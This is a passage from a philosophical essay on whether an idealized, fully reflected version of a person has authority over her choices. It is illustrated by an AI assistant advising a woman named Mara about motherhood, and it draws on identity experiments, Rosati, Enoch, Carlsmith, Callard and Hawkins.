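Crone (2020), in *Personal identity, transformative experiences, and the future self*, argues that the replacement model confuses numerical identity with core personality. It is circular to explain why a new individual has come into existence by calling the experience transformative, so the model needs an independent theory of what makes someone the same individual. Crone applies the psychological view and finds that parenthood does not seem to disrupt beliefs and desires nearly enough to create a new individual. A new mother would naturally say, "Before I gave birth, I didn't know how this would change the way I see things", using "I" for who she was before the birth and who she is now.

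This last piece of evidence is weak, since a perfect copy of the mother, made that morning, would say "I" in the same way. Crone's point about how much stays the same is stronger. A woman who has had a child may go out less and worry more about her health, but keep her political and moral beliefs. Crone suspects that many changes of this kind don't deserve to be called transformations.

Chan (2019), in *Transformed By Faith*, accepts that the person survives but thinks losing her practical identity matters more than Crone's example suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chan thinks practical identity determines what is in a person's self-interest. Pascal's Wager is the argument that people should try to believe in God because believers stand to gain infinite happiness. Chan replies that faith would change the unbeliever too much for the believer's happiness to benefit him. The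 same reply could apply if the assistant told Mara how contented she would be as a mother.

Taken strictly, Chan's argument wrongly implies that teaching a ten-year-old to read is not in her interest, because the main benefits go to an adult with very different preferences and goals. Chan could answer that the child has few settled commitments to lose. That seems reasonable, but it makes the loss a matter of degree, and Mara's case would then depend on how central independence is to her practical identity.

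### Seeing it from the inside

The later person may also seem like someone else because Mara cannot imagine being her. David Velleman distinguishes imagining what Napoleon saw at Austerlitz from imagining *being* Napoleon as he looked out over the field. To do the second, a person would have to remove every trace of herself from the picture, which is probably impossible. Paul draws a similar distinction for future selves. Mara can imagine herself, with her present love of quiet, holding a crying baby at three in the morning. But according to Paul, she cannot occupy the viewpoint of the mother, who has a mother's preferences.

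This may describe the feeling of estrangement well, but it is a poor test of whether Mara would survive. According to the encyclopedia, people generally cannot empathize in this way with their distant future selves, even without a dramatic change. If being unable to imagine a future self meant not being that person, almost no one would remain the same person into old age.

Marya Schechtman, whose view Crone mentions, asks instead whether the later person has empathic access to her *earlier* life. An idealized self does better on this test. A woman with a perfect memory and imagination might understand exactly why Mara loved her independence at thirty-two, perhaps better than Mara does. She would recognize herself in Mara, even though Mara would see her as a stranger.

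### What people take to be central

Psychologists have asked people which changes would make someone a different person. In the first of five experiments in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 148 Americans read about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. They rated whether the patient was still Jim on a scale from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 2.3 when the operation didn't change his mind at all, 3.7 when he lost his memories, 3.7 when he lost all his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience.

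The score for desires is relevant to Mara's case. Jim no longer wanted anything, which is a far greater loss than ceasing to care about independence, yet people on average leaned slightly toward saying that he was still Jim.

In another experiment, people imagined pills that each removed one trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person, from 0 percent (the same person) to 100 percent (completely different). In the last experiment, people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much each change in him altered his "true self".

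| Type of trait | Removed by a pill (209 people) | Changed in an old friend (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

The other two experiments were more fanciful. When 318 people imagined a soul moving into a new body, they thought moral traits were the most likely to go with it. Another 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89 percent of the pairs that included it, and messiness in 6 percent of the pairs that included messiness.

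In the first of five studies in *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (Molouki and Bartels, 2017), 292 people rated how much they would still be themselves after a change in each of 40 of their own characteristics, from 0 (I will really be myself) to 100 (not at all myself). When the question did not specify whether the change was for better or worse, changes in moral characteristics averaged 63, personality 48, preferences 37 and memories 26.

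"Degree of independence" appears on their list as a personality characteristic, while "values" comes under morality. Mara's fear about losing her independence could belong with either the 48 or the 63, depending on whether she regards it as a trait or a value. The links between her independence and the rest of her life may also matter. In *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept*, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016) propose that people's judgments about whether they remain the same person depend on how they think their features affect one another. If Mara chose her job, her friends and her flat because she values independence, she might think that losing that value would threaten all of them.

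Probably none of these answers concern numerical identity. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, by Everett, Skorburg and Livingston, discusses an objection by the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, who think that people are only reporting how dissimilar someone has become. Nobody supposes that Jim's debts lapse when he loses his conscience. In English, "the same" can mean either identical or similar, but Lithuanian has separate phrases for being one and the same thing (*tas pats*) and being just alike (*toks pats*). Lithuanian participants were more willing to say that someone who had lost his memory was the same person when researchers made this distinction explicit.

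Everett and colleagues answer with an experiment about duties. People imagined that surgeons had swapped the brains of their partner and a stranger, and had to choose which patient to save. There was some evidence that they felt less duty toward the patient with their partner's brain if that patient had lost all moral conscience than if the patient had lost all memories. Everett and colleagues conclude that people are judging more than similarity. But the objection still seems strong, because a woman can feel less bound to a husband who has become cruel without thinking that he is another man.

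Urminsky and Bartels propose that such studies measure "personal continuity", which differs from both all-or-nothing identity and a count of shared features. If so, the results provide little evidence about whether Mara would survive reflection, but they may be quite good evidence about when she would stop feeling like herself.

### Better by whose standard?

People also care about the direction of the change. In Molouki and Bartels's first study, worsening scored 50 on average and improvement scored 27. The philosopher Kevin Tobia found a similar difference with the story of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker who reportedly became cruel after an iron rod went through his skull. People were more likely to say that Gage was still the same man if they read a version in which he began cruel and became kind. Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols, however, found that moral changes threatened identity whether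 they were good or bad.

People's expectations and desires also matter. In the second study, with 299 people, the score for a characteristic getting worse was about 72 if people had expected it to stay the same, but under 40 if they had expected it to decline. In the third, 310 people considered a characteristic they wanted to improve. The score was 15 if the characteristic improved and 33 if it stayed the same, so people can apparently feel less like themselves because they have failed to change.

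The fourth study, with 399 people, separated the self people expected to be from the self they would ideally like to be. Improving brought them closer to their ideal than staying the same did (20 against 37, where lower is closer), but staying the same did slightly better on the question about really being themselves (21 against 26). People evidently do not treat the person they would like to be as simply the person they are, so the fact that reflection is supposed to make Mara wiser may not show that her idealized self is still her.

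There is a larger difficulty in the word "improve". The studies asked people to imagine that their values or their honesty had improved, and each person was free to supply an improvement that she already approved of. That tells us little about a change that she would welcome only after it had happened. Mara now regards losing her love of independence as a decline, while the reflected Mara might regard it as growing up. (Whether it would develop her values or replace them is a separate question.)

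What counts as improvement also depends on who is judging. Everett and colleagues report that people saw a friend as more of a different person if the friend became less moral, but saw an enemy that way if the enemy became *more* moral. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of related research, reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits less special weight, or none, when they judge identity.

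The assistant's wording could therefore affect whether Mara recognizes herself in its prediction. If it told her that she would "become better at relying on people", she might well see the woman she hoped to be. If it told her that she would "stop minding the loss of her freedom", she might protest that this was someone else, although both sentences could describe the same woman. Even neutral wording might alarm her. When Molouki and Bartels told people only that a characteristic would "change", the average score was 44, much closer to the score for getting worse than to that for getting better.

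## If the idealized self is someone else, why should its judgment count?

A lawyer with power of attorney can speak for Mara without being Mara because she chose him and signed the document. The idealized Mara's only comparable source of authority is the instruction "what I would endorse if I had thought it through". That instruction doesn't specify who the idealized Mara would be, and when Mara gave it, she was probably picturing a wiser version of herself, not a woman who had stopped caring about independence.

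Idealizing subjectivists think that the idealized self's attitudes settle what has value for Mara, even if Mara has never authorized her or thought about her. This gives a great deal of authority to someone who may be a different person from Mara.

### What Mara could care about

Rosati's 1995 paper first objects to the advisor's authority, then doubts that one advisor could appreciate every life. As Norlin explains the first objection, Rosati thinks that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that an advisor may need emotional capacities the person lacks. Suppose a man with no empathy freely tells his friends their faults. His advisor has to feel for the friends to understand what this is like for them, and so may want him to stop. But the man may not care what an empathetic version of himself would want. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and learns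 that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the black bottom pie.

Rosati does not require that the person already want what is good for her. In a passage that Shemmer quotes, she says that learning that you would want X under the right conditions must "have pull for you, even if X itself still fails to move you". So Mara need not want a child now. But if she hears, when calm and reasonably well informed, that her idealized self would want her to have one, the news should give her at least some pause. If she is indifferent, Rosati would doubt that the assistant has found Mara's good. Rosati also worries that full information would change a person so much that it might give her some repugnant traits, in which case Mara would be right to be indifferent to what her idealized self wants for her.

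The chocolate comparison may be unfair to the empathetic advisor, who has noticed that the friends are hurt, whereas the chocolate lover just has a different taste. An advisor can also take the man's lack of empathy into account and point out that he will soon have nobody to have dinner with. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert defends the advisor model along similar lines, arguing that the model depends too closely on the actual person's psychology to yield reasons unconnected to her motivation.

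Sarch (2010) questions the requirement itself, examining five of Rosati's arguments that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it and concluding that none succeeds. A weaker requirement would apply only to goods that a person already has. Motherhood might do Mara no good unless she could care about her daughter once she had her, but the prospect would not have to move her at thirty-two. This weaker requirement is more plausible, but it doesn't explain why she should listen to her idealized self *now*.

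Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are among her motives. Suppose Mara is impatient with children but admires people who aren't. Her admiration is as much a fact about her as her impatience, and an idealization can start from both. The reply explains why advice from someone with different emotional capacities can matter to her, since she may wish she had those capacities, but not why she should listen to an advisor whose new traits she doesn't admire.

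In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) asks why anyone should object less to being subject to the values of an ideal self than to those of a stranger. The paper describes Mr. R., who was paralyzed from the neck down in a fall from a horse and asks a few days later for his ventilator to be disconnected. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern believes that Mr. R. is not himself.

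Ben-Moshe thinks much depends on whether Mr. R. could come to recognize the authority of his truer or more ideal self by deliberating from his present point of view. If he could recognize it only after a nonrational conversion or a blow to the head, its values would be nearly as foreign to him as society's. If he talks things through over a long period and still prefers to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants.

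This answer works well for the modest idealization Ben-Moshe has in mind, the current self with a better imagination or more coherent values. It works less well for a thousand years of reflection. Each step might be good deliberation, so in a sense Mara could come to recognize the authority of the woman at the end. But the person who recognized it would be that woman, or someone very much like her.

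### Advice that an advisor could justify

Shemmer suggests a stricter test, under which an advisor should be able, at least in principle, to justify her advice to the actual person. If that person could not follow the justification, someone they have good reason to trust must be able to, or the advice is an imposition.

Suppose a man's fully informed self converts to a religion, and his information permits the conversion but does not require it. The convert now thinks the man's ordinary self should convert too, but the ordinary self has no good reason to, even if he learns what the convert wants for him. By this test, the convert must not recommend conversion to him.

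The test allows a warning that a glass of supposed gin contains petrol, because the drinker wants to stay alive and someone could show him what is in the glass. But it rules out some harmless advice. Suppose the actual person has tasted only chocolate ice cream, while his advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that tasting vanilla *caused* the advisor's preference but gives the actual person no reason to share it, unless vanilla serves something he already wants. The advisor cannot reply that the actual person would get more pleasure from vanilla, because the theory was supposed to explain pleasure and well-being in terms of desire. He also cannot say that vanilla produces a delight the actual person already seeks, since nobody could check that the two delights feel the same.

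Shemmer thinks Railton's theory is coherent only with restrictions like these, and that the restrictions make it conflict with ordinary beliefs about well-being. One example is a homophobe whose fully informed self spends two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man and comes back without his prejudice. Most of us think the homophobe would be better off if he lost his prejudice too. But he could not reasonably accept his informed self's advice, because as far as he can tell, the isolation has driven that self insane. Anyone who keeps the restricted theory must therefore deny that the change would be good for him.

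The ice cream result seems too strict. Sobel points out that people happily ask locals which restaurants are good, and that it would be weird to refuse because the locals' desires are threateningly alien. "Try it, you might like it" can be a good reason for someone who has often liked what people with similar tastes recommend, but it depends on her tastes staying much the same. Mara's idealized self could tell her that people like her are usually lonelier at seventy than they expect, and show her the evidence. But if it could say only "I used to care about independence too, and then I stopped", Mara would be in the same position as the convert's counterpart.

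### Why idealize at all?

These tests assume that an idealized self is worth consulting. Enoch challenges this with his example of the watch, which makes sense to repair only if there is a correct time for it to get wrong. Sobel presents Enoch's objection as a dilemma. If wanting things makes them good, the natural view is that people's actual wants do this, but then it is good for the drinker to have his petrol. Idealized wants give more sensible answers, but someone who idealizes *because* the answers are more sensible seems to have known the right answers already, without relying on anyone's wants.

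Enoch considers several defenses of idealization. One is that people already check their wants by learning more about what they want, so perhaps a theory of value should follow this practice. He answers that the best explanation of this practice is that people believe, perhaps falsely, that value is there to be discovered. He objects less strongly to philosophers who regard ordinary thinking about value as partly confused and offer idealized wants as a replacement for it. Sobel notes that this is a large concession, because many prominent defenders of such theories offer them as replacements of this kind.

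The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives a reason not to rely on actual attitudes. If disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for me, I could never be mistaken about what is wrong, and I would have no reason to reflect. This is a good argument against taking people's present attitudes as final, but Enoch could say it supports him, because anyone who wants room for mistakes seems to think there is something to be mistaken about.

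Sobel thinks there is, but that it can be a fact about what an option would be like rather than about value. He also finds it odd to accuse subjectivists of rigging their theory to get the answers they want, because critics usually complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. If that were true, subjectivists couldn't use full information to rig the theory.

In *Normative Reasons*, Jurjako defends idealization by comparing value with color. A white shirt looks orange under some street lamps, and someone who thinks an object's color depends on how it looks to people can still tell us to look at the shirt in daylight. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's reply.

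That reply lets the assistant correct Mara's understanding of her options, but gives it no reason to prefer a later Mara who has the same understanding and cares less about independence. Dorsey also thinks subjectivists should idealize people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

### A mind the size of a galaxy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described idealizing subjectivism as something like his best guess about the nature of value, but he thinks people talk too casually about "full information". Having it would change him far more than a little extra experience would. He asks us to imagine a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

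Galaxy Joe shows Joe his ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe is tempted to create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a ridiculous mistake. Joe knows that he would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he can't tell from this whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

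Carlsmith doubts that idealizing subjectivists need to settle whether galaxy Joe is still Joe, because what is valuable relative to Joe could depend on galaxy Joe's attitudes even if they are two different people. Perhaps psychological continuity between them is enough. He seems right that authority does not require identity, but giving up that requirement makes authority harder to explain. Many possible beings could develop out of Joe, including through some forms of brainwashing, and they can't all have authority over him.

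Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a particular place in its software. They could make Clippy far more intelligent and then look in that place to check that its goal had not changed. But a person has a tangle of wants, habits, principles and half-made plans. Idealization is supposed to turn this tangle into a coherent set of values, so there is no earlier coherent set to check the result against. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right idealization and finds problems with all of them.

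We could choose the idealization without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information is the most attractive candidate, because someone who had it would know everything the world could teach her. But we could also ask what a dog would value if it had full information. Perhaps an enormous intelligence could develop out of a dog, but it would be strange to give that intelligence much authority over whether to put the original dog down.

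Information may also fail to settle the hardest question, which is what to value. Carlsmith draws on an idea associated with David Hume, that facts alone cannot determine what anyone should want for its own sake. If the facts Mara knows now don't settle how much independence matters compared with closeness to other people, knowing *all* the facts won't settle it either. She could try to reach reflective equilibrium by adjusting her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together, but she would have to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Physicists can check which ways of reasoning lead to true predictions, but if there is no independent truth about value, Mara has no similar test for her reasoning.

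The assistant could rely on Mara's actual attitudes and idealize her in whatever way she now thinks best. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition similarly appeals to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But Mara may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about having a child, trusting cool analysis on some days and thinking it misses the point on others.

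Even if she had a settled view about how to reflect, it is unclear why it should overrule her view about independence, since both are just attitudes she has. If she learned that her favorite method of reflection would end her love of independence, she might reasonably count this against the method. Letting her view decide the method would also make her infallible about methods of reflection, although the point of idealizing was to allow for mistakes. Some people would choose a method that never exposed them to the facts they most needed to know.

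The assistant could rely on Mara's idealized attitudes and ask which idealization an idealized Mara would choose, but it would first need to know which idealized Mara to ask. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

A procedure could escape the circle by ratifying itself, but that would give Mara almost no reason to trust it. A procedure *P* is self-ratifying if *P*(Mara), the person it would make out of Mara, approves of *P*. A procedure that made Mara long for a large family would probably pass this test, because it would also teach her the value of family. One that made her a contented hermit would probably pass too. A competent brainwasher who made her live for paperclips could also make her grateful for the brainwashing. Failing the test might be more informative, because it would be a bad sign if even *P*(Mara)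 wished that she had never begun.

Mara might combine these approaches by starting with a method she trusts and having others check it. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and taking no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of thinking about it. He then wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, and it feels to him like a game of naming the largest number. In practice people stop when they run out of time, but a procedure that *defines* what is valuable needs a better reason to stop at a particular point.

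### Choosing whom to heed

Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves have authority over her only if she gives it to them. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset by the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend can simply reject that self. Even if he would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to choose how to respond to it.

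This is what Carlsmith calls an active view of ethics, a term he adapts from the philosopher Ruth Chang. On a passive view, a person finds out what the correct standard is and conforms to it. He argues that idealizing subjectivists who are entirely passive can end up reasoning in a circle. Suppose that "good" is defined as whatever a person would believe to be good if she had full information, and that a woman who already has full information wonders whether pleasure is good. By this definition, the answer depends on her own opinion, which she is still trying to form, so at some point she has to make up her mind without copying anyone.

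He still finds hypothetical selves useful. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives vividly. The ghost is not much cleverer than he is and cannot redesign itself. If it said "don't", he would be inclined to listen, partly because he understands what it is. When he imagines the ghost copying itself, altering its mind and founding a civilization, he is at first strongly inclined to defer to it, but his confidence fades as its values become harder to understand. Mara could treat her idealized selves the same way. She might trust the Mara who had spent a month talking to parents and to people who had never had children, and be interested in what the thousand-year Mara thinks without being especially inclined to obey her.

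This is an attractive view of how to use imaginary advisors, but it brings back some of the infallibility that idealization was meant to remove. If Mara's choice of advisor creates the standard, it is hard to see how she could choose the wrong one. Carlsmith accepts that such a choice is in a sense infallible, and he has no worked-out account of why it would not be arbitrary. He can still say that Mara makes a mistake when she drinks petrol thinking it is gin, because she fails by a standard she already has. It is harder for him to explain why someone would be mistaken to give authority to the first advisor who flatters her.

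### If the ideal selves disagree

Mara would not have to choose an advisor if all reasonable ways of reflecting led to the same conclusion. An idealizing subjectivist can hope for this convergence, but nobody knows whether it would happen.

A more modest answer tolerates some indeterminacy. Carlsmith's idealized selves may disagree about a great deal, but he doubts that many of them would want him to devote his life to eating bricks. If none of the remotely plausible ones would, he can call brick-eating a mistake without deciding which of them has authority. Similarly, all of Mara's idealized selves might want her to leave a job that is ruining her health, even if they were evenly divided about having a child. I think this is the best use of idealized selves if value depends on attitudes, though it helps Mara least with the question she finds hardest.

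Some people think that Mara should bet on convergence anyway. If reflection converges, she loses something by ignoring it, and if it doesn't, every outcome is on the same footing and she loses nothing by following it. The second half of this argument is wrong for anyone who already has firm convictions. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 0.6 chance of convergence. By her present lights, ignoring an answer on which all good reflection converged would cost her 10, and giving up her independence for the result of one arbitrary path would cost her 20. Her expected losses are then

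0.6 × 10 = 6 if she keeps to her convictions, and 0.4 × 20 = 8 if she follows the reflection.

She should keep to her convictions. If she had no settled view, the 20 would fall to nearly zero and the bet would make sense.

Another proposal is that Mara should follow the advice of the ideal self she would *choose* to be if she were aware of all her ideal selves. The reason is that these selves disagree, and she can judge them only from her present perspective. The chosen self is like a trustee, whom the present Mara appoints but who then uses her own judgment. Defenders prefer this to a vote among the ideal selves, because a person might have no motivation to act on the combined votes of so many selves with quite different reasons.

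It may seem odd to give the last word to the present Mara, whose ignorance was the reason for idealizing in the first place. Defenders answer that every candidate is already fully informed and coherent, so she can no longer choose petrol by accident. Nor must she choose the candidate most like herself. A committed environmentalist might be expected to choose the version of herself who becomes a climate scientist, but feel a thrill of recognition at the eco-terrorist. (The example also shows how little the proposal does to rule out terrible choices.)

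However, the actual Mara can't survey all her ideal selves. If she could, she would know far more than any human being, and studying so many possible lives might well change what she wanted. The Mara making the appointment would then be another idealized self, and we could ask what gives her the right to choose. The proposal works better as practical advice that Mara look closely at a few possible future selves and ask which one she would want to become.

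### The advisor as an expert

A moral realist has a simpler answer, because she thinks that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitude to them. For her, idealizing Mara is a way of making Mara's judgments about value more accurate. Enoch is a realist of this kind, and Manne and Sobel discuss his "Robust Realism", on which there are normative truths and facts, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*.

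For realists, the idealized Mara is an expert whose advice counts because she is likely to be right. Like a doctor, she doesn't have to be the person she advises. Realists also don't need a procedure to approve itself, because they think a good procedure is one that leads to the truth. On their view, there is a fact about whether galaxy Joe has gone wrong, even if Joe will never know it.

Realists still need some reason to think that reflection is reliable, and disagreement among the ideal selves is a bigger problem for them than for subjectivists. If half of Mara's idealized selves say that she ought to have a child and the other half say that she ought not to, the procedure that produced them is right at most half the time, so the assistant would do no worse by tossing a coin. A subjectivist can say that the question has no single answer, but a realist who thinks it has one must say that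 idealizing Mara is a poor way to find it.

Critics also object that realism could make Mara's good alien to her, since something might be good for her even if no amount of thought would make her care about it. Alwood, in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, replies that every theory of well-being must allow that people can be alienated from their own good. This seems fair, since a subjectivist who defers to a galaxy-sized Mara may ask the actual Mara to give up everything she loves for something she cannot understand.

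A sensible realist will also accept that much of what is good for Mara depends on what she is like. A quiet house may be much better for someone who loves solitude than for someone who doesn't. So if having a child would turn a woman who loves solitude into one who hates an empty house, even a perfect expert on value would need to know whether the plan should suit her earlier or later tastes.

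## Which changes develop a person's values and which replace them?

Mara might gladly take advice from a future self whose values had developed from her own, but refuse it from one whose values had replaced them. Her assistant would therefore need a way to tell development from replacement. Carlsmith describes two cases we can use to try out the proposed tests.

In the first case, a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convert her too. She is now inclined to call the novel brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had shown her a better way to live.

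In the second case, people who spend time in a bliss machine come to regard that time as the highest good. The machine sends strong reward signals to their brains, but travel, good food and love do much the same. Someone who now values other things above pleasure would agree with the machine's users after trying it. She might have acquired an addiction she approves of, or she might have discovered how good the experience is.

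A useful test should tell us something about these cases without our first having to decide whether egoism or bliss is worth choosing.

### Would another message have worked as well?

Carlsmith credits a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman for one test, which treats a change in a person's values as suspect if whatever caused it would have instilled different values just as well. If a fiery orator could convince Mara of anything, the fact that he convinced her doesn't count in favor of what he said.

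A publisher could apply this test to the novel. Suppose 60 of every 100 altruists who read it become egoists. The author then writes a second version, with the same charm and plot twists, that recommends altruism to egoists. If this also converts 60 in 100, the writing probably explains the conversions, and the altruist has a good reason not to read the book. If it converts only 5, readers of the original seem to be responding to egoism itself. That still doesn't show that the change is growth. As Carlsmith points out, some ideas might take over a mind because of their content.

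The bliss machine looks worse because its engineers could presumably attach the same reward to sorting buttons, and its users would then prize that. But people also grow attached to their home town, and would have grown attached to a different one if they had been born there. Mara would probably love whichever daughter she had. If a change were discredited just because it could have attached someone to something else, a mother's love for her child would be discredited too.

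People usually object to a process that can lead anywhere because it is unlikely to lead to the truth. That objection is fair against an orator who can persuade people that two plus two is five, but it has much less force for an idealizing subjectivist, who thinks there is no independent truth about value for the process to miss. The fact that a process can lead anywhere is still a useful warning sign, since a manipulator would like a method that works for any message, but it does not prove that a change is bad.

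### From inside or from outside?

Perhaps values develop when a change begins from what the person already cared about. Bernard Williams contrasted advice that someone could reach by sound deliberation from her existing desires and commitments with something closer to conversion. Telling a climber to eat pasta because she wants to reach the summit and is prone to altitude sickness is advice of the first sort. (The philosopher George Tsai worries that even help like this can interfere with a person's right to be the author of her own life.)

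By this test, the novel could either develop the altruist's values or replace them. If she secretly resents how much she gives away, it might lead her to egoism by bringing out that resentment, and the change would count as development. If she gives gladly, it would count as replacement. The machine is harder to classify. She has liked pleasure all her life, so its defenders could say that it only strengthened something already there. Christine Korsgaard would not accept this, because she places a person's own inclinations outside that person's rational will. On her view, a person is governed from outside as much when she smokes just because she feels like it as when she smokes just because a friend offered her a cigarette.

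Some philosophers reject the test, partly because people are bad at tracing where their values came from. People often absorb the values that feel core to them slowly in early childhood, while the influences that feel foreign came later and had a stronger impact. Mara may have picked up her love of independence from her mother, and a new friend who seems to be changing her may only be reviving a wish she buried years ago.

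These critics also reinterpret Thomas Hill's 1973 example of the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, entertains the guests he chooses, moves for his job, and hardly forms any aims of her own. Hill thinks her fault is servility. The critics reply that much of what is wrong lies in the life itself, which seems to consist of dull evenings, disposable friendships and bad sex. They suggest that she has too few influences rather than too many. If she had joined a feminist group, she might have found friends who valued her and helped her to leave. Their influence would also have come from outside, so distrusting outside influences could have kept her from leaving.

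The critics would rather ask whether someone is a good influence and whether a change is good. They admit that a relaxed attitude to influence may leave people open to abuse. Their approach also still leaves open whose judgment of the change should count. Most people would say that the novel makes its readers worse, but its readers would disagree.

### When replacement is good for someone

One way to judge a change is by its effect on the person's welfare. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, describes Sharon, a talented painter with recurring severe depression. Sharon has come to see her illness as something she must endure to be creative, and is even a little proud of it. A medication would end the depressions, but it would also alter her personality, and she would give up painting. She does not want this. Yet if she took the medication, she would find other work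 just as fulfilling, form lasting relationships, and later consider the decision excellent. Hawkins thinks the change would be good for Sharon even though it would alter many of her values.

Chloe's life is going fairly well when a scientist offers to erase her mind and give her a personality better suited to happiness. Most people, including Hawkins, think that this could not be best for her, even if the life that followed went better. Hawkins thinks that Chloe would survive the change, since it makes sense to fear pain that one will suffer after losing all one's memories. Hawkins therefore doesn't explain the judgment by saying that the woman who woke up would be someone else. Theories of the self that count Chloe as replaced are also too vague to rule out that Sharon would be replaced too.

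Hawkins prefers to explain the difference by what a person loses during the transition. After a radical change, she may lose her old friends and projects years before she has built up new ones. Suppose a woman's present life is worth 6 a year to her. If she changed, her life would be worth −2 a year for five years and 8 a year after that.

| Years left | Total if she stays as she is | Total if she changes |
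|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 × 6 = 240 | 5 × (−2) + 35 × 8 = 270 |
| 15 | 15 × 6 = 90 | 5 × (−2) + 10 × 8 = 70 |

The change is worth making for someone with forty years left but not for someone with fifteen. Sharon is young, and depression is already damaging her relationships, so she has much to gain and less to lose than Chloe. Chloe would have to rebuild everything, and Hawkins doubts that her new life would often be good enough to make up for that.

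The implications for the bliss machine depend on what welfare is. If pleasure is all that matters, the user loses almost nothing in the transition, because the bliss begins at once. If friendships and projects matter in themselves, the user may lose them for good. In the case of the novel, Hawkins deliberately sets morality aside, so the calculation leaves out the people the altruist would stop helping.

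Sharon's case shows why Mara should be careful about treating "that would replace my values" as a decisive objection. But Sharon now suffers a great deal, in ways almost anyone would want to end. Mara is not ill, and she and her reflected self would disagree about the value of her independence.

### Working toward a value one only half grasps

A medication would change Sharon whether or not she tried to understand what she was gaining. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) considers people who work to acquire new values, and asks how such a change can be their own doing. She begins with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it does not follow from them, the change seems to have happened to her without being her own doing.

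*Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard 2017) compares two changes in Callard's own life. She stopped being a vegetarian because refusing her Hungarian relatives' food conflicted with her commitment to being a good guest. She calls this self-cultivation, since she already valued hospitality and could see exactly what she would gain. But when she began a doctorate in classics, she could have given only a vague reason, such as wanting a fulfilling life. She saw enough good in the work to want to learn more, and its value became clearer to her as she translated thousands of pages, a process she calls aspiration.

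Callard avoids the dilemma by letting the later self set the standard. The student looks up to her later self, who loves classics, and tries to acquire that self's point of view. The earlier self has no special authority just because she came first, since by that reasoning a still earlier self would have a better claim, and so on back to early childhood.

Callard (2016) argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that learning to value something new cannot be understood as satisfying values one already has. A person who is learning to value something therefore acts on reasons she could not have worked out from her present desires. If this is right, the test of internal origin, which counts a change as development only if it comes from the person's existing values, excludes some real growth.

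Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that we need a special kind of reason to explain how people come to value new things. He used to detest running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge. As he got fitter, running became easier and he noticed new things to enjoy in it, until he loved it for its own sake. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and their balance changed over time. This seems a good account of running, and it suggests that the line between self-cultivation and aspiration is less sharp than Callard thinks.

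Katsafanas also observes that Callard's aspirants all have people to learn from. Mara could learn from mothers she admires, or from contented people who live alone. But a self that had reflected for a thousand years might value something nobody has valued before, and then no one could show her whether she was getting closer to it.

Neither of Carlsmith's cases looks like aspiration as he describes them. One person picks up the novel for a train journey and the other tries the machine out of curiosity, so neither is working toward new values. But suppose a tired altruist suspects that living for oneself has some value, and studies the novel for a year to find out what it is. According to *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, nobody can learn to see value that doesn't exist, so a person cannot aspire to a pursuit that has none, such as becoming a gangster. Whether the altruist is aspiring therefore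 depends on whether egoism has any value. The same is true of someone who spends months learning to appreciate the machine.

Callard acknowledges that she is discussing only changes for the better. Her account of aspiration convincingly describes how people grow when we already agree that they have grown, but it gives us no independent way to decide whether they have.

It does explain why Mara's assistant could not aspire for her. Callard points out that a patient who wants a cure can leave the medicine to her doctor, but an aspirant has to grasp the value herself.

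### Small steps, each with approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a more practical approach in a comment on Carlsmith's argument. We might take "little baby steps", with each version of a person approving the next, instead of settling for any idealized self that approves of itself. A slightly improved Mara would be better placed than Mara to choose the next improvement.

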